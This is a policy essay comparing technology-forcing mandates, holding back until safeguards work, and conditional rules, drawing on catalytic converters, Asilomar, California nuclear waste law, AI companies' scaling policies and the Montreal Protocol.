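Neither the government nor rival carmakers knew much about any one company's progress. The consent decree that settled the antitrust case in 1969 had barred carmakers from exchanging unpublished information about pollution devices and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission limits, according to a timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that, because of the decree, no one knew where the technology stood. In his account, the EPA's assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 gave the missing information to suppliers, consumer advocates and the agency itself.

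Volvo applied for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The EPA held hearings that April and subpoenaed eight other vehicle makers, along with makers of catalysts and other exhaust equipment. It collected data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met both limits, and none had covered 50,000 miles. Many of the records did not describe the car, the fuel or the reason for the test.

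William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's administrator, refused the suspension in May 1972. He reasoned that the companies had not shown that the technology would be unavailable, because his staff could predict from the data that the companies would probably succeed. All the applicants except Volvo sued.

In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back, though it accepted most of the theory of forcing. The judges rejected General Motors' argument that "available" technology had to exist when a company applied, because development could continue during the two years of preparation for production. They were also inclined to accept that the Act permitted a smaller choice of models, provided the industry could meet basic demand for new cars, because hot rodders' tastes did not outweigh clean air.

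The judges did not accept the EPA's arithmetic. The agency predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a deterioration factor. For Ford it used factors of 0.80 for hydrocarbons and 0.83 for carbon monoxide, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles, its predicted emissions at 50,000 would be 0.24 grams using the EPA's factor, within the limit of 0.41, and 0.75 grams using the Academy's. The agency based its predictions on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical GM car, for which it combined the untreated exhaust of a real GM car with the performance of another firm's converter, measured mainly on Fords.

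So the court divided the burden of proof. The companies had to show that they could not comply, by the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, and they did so with their test results. If the EPA wanted to override those results with a prediction, it had to show that its prediction method was reliable.

The judges chose this allocation by comparing the two possible mistakes. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency could repair a wrong refusal by relaxing the limits later, but could not repair a wrong suspension: "You can correct the one; you probably can't correct the other." The court thought a wrong refusal was the worse mistake. It could cost jobs, and drivers who disliked the new cars might keep their dirtier old ones. The Academy expected a one-year suspension to have only a small effect on total pollution, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon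 and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. In the earlier formula, *F* was large and *H* small, so the agency needed a high *p* before it could refuse a suspension.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges could evaluate deterioration factors. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided.

Ruckelshaus held more hearings and in April 1973 granted the suspension, with interim limits. In California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, he set limits of 0.9 grams per mile for hydrocarbons and 9.0 for carbon monoxide, which he expected to require converters on every passenger car. Elsewhere the limits were 1.5 and 15, which he thought most models could meet without converters. By then he worried mainly about production. A company fitting converters to its whole range at once might run short of parts or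 assemble them badly, so he wanted each company to practise on a smaller market first.

Carmakers still introduced converters in 1975. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that in 1974 the EPA began requiring unleaded petrol for cars that had them. Carmakers could not have solved the lead problem alone, so the mandate on them needed a companion rule for the fuel industry. The final limits came later. Lee and colleagues report that the hydrocarbon target slipped from 1975 to 1980 and the carbon monoxide target from 1975 to 1981, when three-way converters, which also treat nitrogen oxides, came into use. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide target from 0.4 to 1.0 grams in 1977. According to Johnson's chronology, the national figure fell below 0.4 only with a voluntary agreement for 2001, a quarter of a century after the original date.

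The Act therefore produced a device on time, but the promised results came five or six years late for two pollutants and far later for the third. Converter research had begun well before 1970, but the law gave companies a reason to make converters durable and build them by the million. The Act also changed the legal position. In 1953 Kenneth Hahn's lawyer had called such requirements void, but Johnson notes that in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld a state's power under the Act to subject a power company to limits that no feasible technology could yet meet.

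### Threats that a regulator will not carry out

If the big three carmakers had failed to meet the 1975 standards, the EPA could in theory have stopped them from selling cars. About one American job in seven depended on the car industry, and the D.C. Circuit said the agency would undoubtedly never use this power. Muskie himself had said in debate that he expected Congress to step in first.

Economists call such a threat time-inconsistent because the regulator wants to make it now but will not want to carry it out later. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit, 1988) explains that some rules need heavy investment before they take effect, and that enforcing them becomes very costly to society if companies have not invested. A company that foresees this can make enforcement less likely by not investing. In the model in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*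 (Yao, 1988), an industry that chooses its research jointly does too little of it when the regulator does not know how much the industry could achieve.

A small example shows how much depends on what the regulator does when only one company succeeds. Two carmakers, A and B, each decide whether to develop a cleaner car, and the regulator drops the limit if neither invests. The figures are changes in profit compared with no new rule.

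| | Regulator keeps the limit once one company meets it | Regulator relaxes the limit to what the slower company can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Neither invests | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| Only A invests | A +30, B −50 | A −30, B +10 |
| Both invest | A −20, B −20 | A −20, B −20 |

In the middle column, A gains by investing if B does not, because it takes B's customers. If B does invest, A still does better by investing, because it loses 20 instead of 50. The same is true for B, so both invest. In the right-hand column, if A invests alone, it pays for research and new tooling and ends up selling a more expensive car that drives worse, while B picks up some of its buyers. Neither invests, whatever it expects the other to do.

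The D.C. Circuit feared that the EPA would hold firm until 1974 and then relax the limits so that General Motors could stay in business. Ford had concentrated on the catalysts that the EPA judged most effective, while General Motors had relied mainly on a different type, so a late relaxation would have made Ford suffer for its lead. Cleaner engines of the time accelerated less well and burned more fuel, so being ahead would not have helped Ford sell cars. This answers Allen better than any appeal to the economy does. Even when a regulator can quietly relax a mandate, doing so puts the companies that took it seriously at a disadvantage, which they will remember.

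If A and B could sign a contract, they would agree not to invest in either column, because every other cell leaves them worse off in total. The carmakers' 1955 agreement to share inventions royalty-free had a similar effect. The ban on sharing research that left the EPA so badly informed may therefore also have helped the mandate, by making each company worry about what the others were doing. This is an inference from the theory and is hard to test on a single industry.

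Some evidence suggests that carmakers responded to how credible the regulator was. Kohler, Whitmarsh, Michie and colleagues (2008), in *Regulator credibility*, report that General Motors and Ford invested heavily. They cite Gerard and Lave (2005), whose *Implementing technology-forcing policies* suggests that Chrysler may have held back because it did not expect enforcement, since Congress had left the EPA so few administrative options. Airbags are a useful comparison because regulators ordered the same companies to fit automatic crash protection from 1973. Lee and colleagues summarise earlier work by Gerard and Lave, who thought the safety agency less credible than the EPA because it could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA needed an act of Congress to do so. The EPA's lack of discretion seems to have both strengthened and weakened its credibility. It made small delays hard to obtain,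 but it left closing the factories as the main penalty, a threat few people believed.

Lee and colleagues are not satisfied with the airbag comparison because it assumes, without examining the engineering, that the companies could have mastered both technologies in the time allowed. If airbags were harder to master, the difference in results is weaker evidence about regulators than it appears.

A threat is more believable when carrying it out would do limited damage. American fuel economy rules fine a company according to how many cars it sells, which hurts the company without putting it out of business. Ruckelshaus's California limits put only a tenth of the market at risk. An uncertain threat can also be credible, and *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that in some settings a government does best to regulate with a probability below one. The D.C. Circuit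 thought the suspension clause made the 1976 deadline firmer, reasoning that officials find it easier to insist on a harsh rule that has a narrow exception.

### Rivals and suppliers who want the rule

The middle column of the example depends on someone profiting from a strict limit. Puller (2006) models this case formally in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*. A regulator sets a standard, companies choose how much to spend on finding cheaper ways to meet it, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they found. A company that finds a cheaper method makes a tighter rule more likely, which is unwelcome in itself but can benefit the company if the rule hurts its competitors more.

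With a single company, only the unwelcome effect operates. In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist facing a regulator who cannot commit does no research, and society gets 83% of the possible benefit from regulation, compared with 98% under a regulator who can. With two competing companies, society gets 99% even without commitment, because neither company will risk leaving the research to the other. This result weakens as more of one company's technology spills over to its rival, and once spillover reaches 80%, both stop innovating. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the functions and parameters he chose, so the direction of the effects matters more than the percentages.

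Companies that develop a technology early may favour rules that require it. Whirlpool invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules, which annoyed Maytag. DuPont, a leading developer of substitutes for the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, planned to stop making the old ones ahead of schedule, which some analysts read as an attempt to speed up regulation. A regulator that relies on such a company for evidence of feasibility may write the company's product into law. In 1991, Unocal gave California's air regulators research on cleaner petrol without mentioning that it had applied for patents. The state's standard overlapped with the patent claims, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners who infringed.

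In the car case, pressure came from several sources. Catalyst and reactor makers supplied 116 of the 500 test vehicles, so the EPA did not depend on the carmakers alone. Ruckelshaus complained that carmakers slowed development by keeping these suppliers at arm's length. Honda and Toyo Kogyo, the maker of Mazda cars, planned to sell engines that met low limits without a catalyst, and Ruckelshaus hoped that California's buyers would give them an early trial. The Department of Transportation's report later attributed the spread of the three-way converter partly to technology-minded carmakers' wish to defend their American market shares.

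### Paying for the invention instead

A government can also get a technology developed by rewarding whoever produces it. Research subsidies fund the attempt whether or not it works. Prizes and purchase commitments pay only for success, so the public loses little beyond administrative costs if the technology proves impossible. A mandate puts the cost of failure on companies and their customers. When a safeguard may not be possible at all, a prize therefore risks less money than a mandate.

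In the example above, a prize of 35 for a working device would turn A's loss of 30 into a gain of 5, and A would invest even if it expected the regulator to back down. But B would keep selling its old cars. Phil Myers, the engineering professor who wanted limits to tighten with technology, argued that buyers would not voluntarily pay extra for emission control, because the benefit goes mostly to other people. If he was right, a prize could have produced the converter, but another measure would have been needed to get it into cars.

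In *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) studied the equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power-station smoke. They found that regulation, and even the anticipation of it, did more to stimulate invention than public research money. This is evidence against relying on subsidies alone, but it doesn't show how well a large prize or a guaranteed order would have worked.

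Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) proposes the pull approach for AI. AI companies would get tax credits for safety research, on the model of the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded work on rare diseases and preceded hundreds of approved drugs. Customers would get a credit for buying certified systems, perhaps 10% of what they pay per unit of text. Companies that led on safety would get priority in government contracts, faster security clearances and access to public data for research. Patents with compulsory licensing at modest rates would let a company profit from a safety technique without keeping rivals from using it. A presidential medal would go to about three organisations a year.

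Arbel argues that a credit makes sense even for rich companies because the problem is where they spend their money. He points out that OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and then gave it 1% to 2%. A credit could tip such decisions when they are close. His evidence from a voluntary American safety scheme is weaker. Workplaces in the scheme have injury rates about half their industry's average, but safe workplaces are presumably the most likely to join. He concedes that auditors may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and suggests that labs would gain too little from cheating to bother.

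Arbel's opening example is Volvo, which in 1959 made the three-point seat belt available to every carmaker and built a reputation on safety. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car. Some AI safeguards also protect the buyer, since a business wants a chatbot that outsiders cannot manipulate. Hidden marks in generated images and the removal of weapons knowledge from models mainly protect people who are not customers, so Myers's argument applies to them. Arbel sees incentives as compatible with mandates. He favours incentives partly because he sees little American appetite for binding rules, and he expects incentives to establish practices that a later law could require.

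### An opponent who adapts

Writers on AI more clearly support the claim that mandates produce information than the claim that they spur invention. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell want duties, including the labelling of AI-generated content, imposed early because these duties produce evidence. EU legislators have gone further, requiring such content to be marked under the AI Act while specialists still dispute how well any method works. The Chip Security Act is not quite a case of forcing, because its sponsors maintain that the technology already exists. Ansari opposes mandates for mechanisms that still need research, and the difficulty of making a threat credible supports his objection better than his own arguments do. A government that threatened to withdraw every chatbot because none could reliably mark its output would meet the same disbelief as the EPA did.

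The main objection is that AI safeguards, unlike catalytic converters, face opponents who adapt. Once a catalyst works at a given temperature on a given fuel, it will work on the next car too, and engineers can accumulate small improvements. Someone removing a watermark or faking a chip's location can read about the defence and change tactics, so a safeguard may pass its test on the day the mandate takes effect and fail a month later. The chemistry of the converter was also familiar in 1970, and the remaining problems were mostly durability, fuel and manufacture. For some AI safeguards, it is still uncertain whether any design would work against a capable opponent. Spending more under a deadline raises *p* only if such a design exists.

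A defender of forcing can accept much of this and narrow the claim. A mandate can specify which attackers a safeguard must withstand, and if they are ordinary users with free software rather than intelligence services, engineering effort may be enough. Security companies routinely improve their products against adaptive attackers, and a legal duty would give them more customers. This argument is convincing where stopping casual misuse is worth the cost, but it does little to justify mandating a safeguard whose whole purpose is to stop the most capable attackers.

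The car rules also faced adaptive opponents in the companies they regulated. Johnson describes how Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that ran the nitrogen oxide controls fully only under the conditions of the official test. The cars passed but polluted more on the road than the law allowed. Better chemistry would not have prevented this. A regulator who forces the development of an AI safeguard should expect the same from some suppliers, and would need testers who vary their methods and keep attacking the product after approval.

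## The case for holding back: no risky activity until the safeguard works

Carmakers sold tens of millions of cars while their engineers worked on the catalytic converter. Congress could accept that because smog clears as cleaner cars replace dirty ones. An epidemic started by an engineered microbe can't be reversed this way, and neither can the theft of an AI model that can help someone design a weapon. For harms like these, some people would allow no risky activity until the safeguard works.

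Holding back differs from forcing because the law does not order anyone to invent anything. Whoever wants to go ahead must first show that the safeguard works. The threat of refusal is also easier to carry out, because refusing permission for something that has not started puts nobody out of work, whereas the EPA could hardly have closed the car industry. This advantage shrinks as the activity grows, so the case for holding back is strongest early on, when people know least about the harm.

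Suppose an activity brings a benefit of 30 in each of two periods and, without a safeguard, an expected harm of 40 in each. A working safeguard would remove the harm, and the probability that one will be ready for the second period is 0.4. Forbidding the activity until the safeguard works has an expected value of 0.4 × 30 = 12. Allowing it from the start has an expected value of −10 in the first period and 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × (−10) = 6 in the second, for a total of −4.

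If *p* is the probability that the safeguard will be ready, the advantage of holding back is (40 − 30)(2 − *p*), which is positive whatever *p* is. Someone who thinks the safeguard nearly impossible and someone who expects it next year should therefore both hold back for now, if they agree that the unprotected activity does more harm than good. If they think the benefit exceeds 40, neither should. Doubts about feasibility matter mainly because they weaken the excuse that a safeguard will be ready in time. The example assumes that holding back does not change *p* and that nobody else takes up the activity, and critics dispute both assumptions.

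### Bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in people, some of them worried that a strain carrying dangerous genes might escape and spread. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* says leading researchers called for a voluntary moratorium on such experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, more than 140 scientists from 13 countries attended, and no discipline had voluntarily stopped experiments in a new field before.

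The moratorium created a difficulty, because nobody could measure the danger without doing some of the experiments. The biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who was there, said that benefits and hazards were "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". *Trust in Science*, which quotes him, explains that this problem is harder to escape with microbes than with many other technologies, since even research carries a risk of release. The conference's answer was containment in proportion to the estimated risk. Some containment was physical, such as sealed laboratories. The geneticist Roy Curtiss also proposed a biological kind, a mutant *E. coli* that would self-destruct if it escaped, and volunteered to make it, as TIME's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported.

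The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of the research, issued guidelines in mid-1976. They banned a few experiments outright and allowed many others in ordinary laboratories. A middle class of experiments, including much work with mammalian DNA, required a specially weakened strain. The strain had to be weak enough that no more than about one cell in 100 million would survive outside laboratory conditions. No such strain existed when the scientists met at Asilomar.

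Some of the scientists had talked of having a weakened strain within weeks, but Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama needed roughly a year. An early mutant could not make a chemical essential to its cell wall, which should have killed it outside the laboratory, but it survived by growing a sticky coat, so the group had to remove its ability to make the coat too. Curtiss called the finished strain chi-1776, for the American bicentennial. It appears in the patent *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, which goes back to an application of September 1976, nineteen months after the conference. Researchers found the strain so feeble that it was awkward to grow, but they used it, and in 1978 a Harvard team got it to produce rat proinsulin.

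By then Curtiss himself thought the precaution excessive. According to the National Library of Medicine, he came to regard experiments with K-12, the standard laboratory strain, as harmless and called for easing the rules. NIH relaxed them from the end of 1978, and most work with K-12 is now exempt, according to UC San Diego's *Escherichia coli Strains and NIH Guidelines*.

Nobody could have known in 1975 that the danger was mostly imaginary, and the wait for protection against it lasted a year or two. It was short partly because the scientists who had to wait badly wanted to do the experiments and had the skill to build the safeguard. The graded rules also helped by letting low-risk work continue, so biologists kept learning how K-12 behaved.

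### Reactors without a place for their waste

California's experience with nuclear power had neither feature. Days before a June 1976 vote on a ballot measure that would have severely restricted nuclear plants, the state legislature passed milder laws. The measure failed by about two to one. One of those laws bars new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. High-level waste is mainly spent fuel, which stays dangerous for many thousands of years.

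In 1978 the commission concluded that the condition had not been met, and San Diego Gas & Electric gave up its planned Sundesert plant. Two other utilities sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed with that argument but unanimously upheld the law. The justices accepted California's explanation that its concern was economic, because a plant with nowhere to send its spent fuel might have to shut early and customers would bear the cost. If the state had based the ban on radiation danger, federal law would have overridden it.

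The condition remains in force, and the commission has never found that it has been met. In 1987 Congress picked Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. The federal government then missed its 1998 deadline for taking the utilities' waste, and work on the site stopped around 2010. Finland has excavated a deep repository, but that does not satisfy California's law, which requires American approval.

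It is hard to say how many reactors the law prevented, because American utilities also stopped ordering them in the late 1970s in states with no such condition. The law also didn't stop waste from accumulating, because it exempted plants already under construction, including Diablo Canyon, which opened in 1985 and still runs.

Curtiss could build the safeguard that he and his colleagues were waiting for, but the utilities could not build theirs, because the federal government controls the disposal of spent fuel. The condition therefore gave nobody both a reason to solve the problem and the power to do it. Other states ended the impasse by repealing similar conditions, including Wisconsin in 2016 and West Virginia in 2022, though no repository had opened.

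A condition that nobody can meet is in effect a permanent ban. Opponents consider this a decisive objection to holding back, but in the example above, when *p* is zero, a permanent ban is worth 0 and allowing the activity is worth −20, so the ban is the right policy if the harm really is that large. A more serious objection is that the harm may have been overestimated. If the true harm is near zero, as it was with K-12, the ban forgoes benefits of 60, and a total ban may also stop the research that would reveal the mistake. The best reply is Asilomar's graded rules, which allowed research to continue. A defender can add that a condition, unlike a plain prohibition, at least specifies what would change the decision.

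### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, would lift the prohibition only once there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

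The first condition resembles California's but is less clearly defined. California named a commission to make the finding, whereas the statement does not specify who would declare a consensus. NIH's threshold of one surviving cell in 100 million gave Curtiss a measurable target, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a system more capable than its makers will remain under control. The second condition is separate from feasibility, because even a perfect safeguard would not lift the prohibition if the public did not want the technology. The statement is short and is not a draft law, so it is fairer to read it as a claim about who bears the burden of proof than as a workable procedure.

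### If-then commitments

AI companies have adopted a narrower version for themselves. Holden Karnofsky named the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model reaches a stated capability, the company must have stated safeguards in place, or else delay or stop. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must first make sure users cannot easily get it to do so.

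The approach lets people who disagree about AI's dangers agree on a plan. Someone who doubts that models will ever reach the threshold gives up little by promising to stop there. The approach also avoids holding back harmless models, much as the NIH guidelines let low-risk experiments go ahead. Pistillo (2025) explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that the companies use capability as a stand-in for risk and presume that a model past the threshold is too dangerous without protection.

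Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to write similar documents and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. According to Pistillo, the main complaints are that companies define the thresholds so loosely that observers could reasonably disagree about whether a model has "meaningfully improved" someone's ability to make a weapon, that the policies differ too much for outsiders to compare them easily, and that some developers promised nothing.

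### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has the longest record. Its first version defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required protections for each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's wording, which was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

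The promise survived the first revisions, but Anthropic changed the requirements around it when they proved hard to meet. The original policy asked for a buffer between the tests and the dangerous capability, so that a model would fail the test well before it became dangerous. In October 2024 the company dropped the buffer's fixed sixfold size because the science of testing could not yet support confident predictions about the right margin. In May 2025, eight days before it first activated its third level, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. Anthropic said the threats in question did not require such protection. That may well be right, but a company that both writes the condition and has to meet it has an incentive to accept such explanations rather than a delay.

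In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

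Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely on security. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, developers protect their models well enough to resist even well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean the fourth of the RAND Corporation's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to fund and complete "moonshot" security research projects. If the recommended protection proves unachievable, the policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. In the table, "highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research.

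| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
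| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Overall risk from the industry is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead by comparison with rivals | To publish an analysis of the competition and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |

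Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases. An insider's defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. The post accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. A critic replying to the LessWrong version says employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that nothing now requires Anthropic to preserve its practical ability to pause, so it may be unprepared if it ever wants to.

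The threshold became an issue sooner than most people expected. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, "based on what we expect from future models", according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Anthropic did not think its newest model had crossed the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

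On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief would need) and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company might extend the delay in January if progress disappoints, and that its shares rose about 7%. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Two days later Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as its current policy, so holding back remains a decision that its executives can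 make and reverse.

### When rivals will not wait

The policy uses the term marginal risk analysis for the comparison in the table's last row, an estimate of how much danger a company's systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. Under a similar clause in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say so publicly, and check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

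The earlier example shows when this reasoning holds. Going ahead without the safeguard was worth −10 in a period, a benefit of 30 minus harm of 40. Suppose one company stops and rivals take up a share *s* of its activity. If they are as careful as it was, the result is −10*s*, which is never worse than −10. If their version does twice the harm, the result is *s* × (30 − 80) = −50*s*, which is worse than −10 once they take up more than a fifth of the activity. Rivals therefore justify going ahead only if they are more dangerous and would take up enough of the activity the company gives up.

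A company is badly placed to judge either point, since it sees little of its rivals' precautions and benefits from judging them harshly. The clauses may also reinforce each other. If each laboratory is allowed to relax because it expects the others to, all of them can end up with weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone.

European regulators have accepted marginal-risk clauses within limits. In July 2026 the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, discussed these clauses with companies that had signed its code of practice. Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that the Office told the companies they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with appropriate evidence and procedural safeguards. Anthropic's requirement of board approval is one such procedure. It is harder to say how much evidence about a rival would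 be enough, because the rival controls most of it.

Amodei (2026) rejects both a unilateral halt and a general one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. This matters because a policy of holding back would require Amodei to demonstrate that AI can be built safely.

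Amodei wants lawmakers to limit how fast AI can be used to build better AI. Nolan reports that Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help develop the next one, and that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait. Unlike a condition, a fixed wait ends on schedule whether or not anyone has shown that the safeguards work.

Defenders of holding back answer that if stopping alone could shift the activity elsewhere, everyone should stop together. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition rather than restraint by one company. Asilomar largely had the advantage of joint restraint, since the scientists who might have defected belonged to a small community and many depended on the same funder. AI developers are richer and answer to rival governments, so a common halt would depend on each side being able to verify that the others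 had stopped. Until that is possible, a company or country that holds back alone has to compare the harm it avoids with the harm its rivals would do in its place.

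## The case for conditional rules: triggers, exceptions and review dates

Advocates of conditional rules think lawmakers don't have to choose between acting and waiting, because they can decide today what will follow from each thing they may learn later. A company can rewrite its own if-then commitments, as Anthropic did, but if a legislature puts the same kind of condition into law, changing it takes a vote.

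A conditional rule's main advantage over plain waiting is that it avoids the delay of legislating after the safeguard is tested. In the earlier example, waiting one period was worth 8, but only if the new law took effect at once. If drafting and passing it takes half the second period, the safeguard prevents harm of only 40, less than its cost of 60. The legislator would then never pass the law, and waiting would be worth nothing. A conditional rule passed in the first period is still worth 8, because it takes effect as soon as the safeguard passes its test.

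*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends conditional rules to public bodies that use or oversee AI. Specified capabilities or incidents would automatically trigger independent review, tighter access or suspension, and officials would revisit the arrangements every three or six months. Xavier built the framework from other people's reports and has not tested it, so evidence that such rules work has to come from older fields.

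### Rules written to be revised

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American rules that officials routinely update as knowledge improves. They call a policy planned adaptation when the government commits in advance to re-examining it from scratch and systematically gathers new facts for that purpose. Only five of 32 initiatives met the definition. The researchers excluded more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried out the initiative or changed a substantive rule. Six of those were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. Other agencies either changed rules without gathering evidence or gathered it without changing rules. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that the agency had changed as a result.

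The best-developed example is the EPA's air quality programme. In 1977 Congress ordered a review of each national standard every five years. For fine particles, it also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The particle standard first covered visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, as studies showed that smaller particles did more harm. McCray and colleagues doubt that the EPA would have redefined the problem as quickly without the reviews. They also explain that a review date produces knowledge by keeping a question open, since nobody has much reason to pay for research on one that officials regard as closed.

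The EPA missed its review deadlines, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered them. A review date is therefore easy to evade unless someone outside the agency can enforce it. Agencies have good reasons to be reluctant, since re-examining old rules costs money and companies resist obeying a rule that may soon be relaxed. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, also points to pressure from regulated firms and competing priorities. In the examples McCray and colleagues trace, outsiders such as Congress imposed the adaptive arrangement on the agency.

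All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule. American air crash investigators, for example, used to belong to the Department of Transportation, whose aviation agency certifies aircraft. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners in 1974, critics accused the aviation agency, the manufacturer and the White House of resisting the investigators' recommendations. Congress made the investigators independent the next year. The responsible authorities have since carried out over 80% of the investigators' more than 10,000 recommendations.

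### Cutting ozone-depleting chemicals before the substitutes were ready

McCray and colleagues also name the Montreal Protocol as a treaty with provisions for planned adaptation. Governments signed it in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Two weeks later, scientists announced measurements that tied CFCs to the Antarctic ozone hole. At the time, no company was making a commercial-scale replacement for the CFC used in car air conditioners.

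The negotiators dealt with this by tightening the obligations in stages. Developed countries would hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They would also freeze halon consumption from 1992. Developing countries that consumed little got ten more years to comply.

A rising scale gives engineers time and investors notice, but companies can abuse it. They may increase output before it starts, so that the cuts apply to a higher baseline. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators prevented this by using 1986, a year already past, as the baseline. Companies may also take the cheap early steps and then campaign against the expensive last one. The negotiators therefore agreed that the last step, a 50% cut, would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

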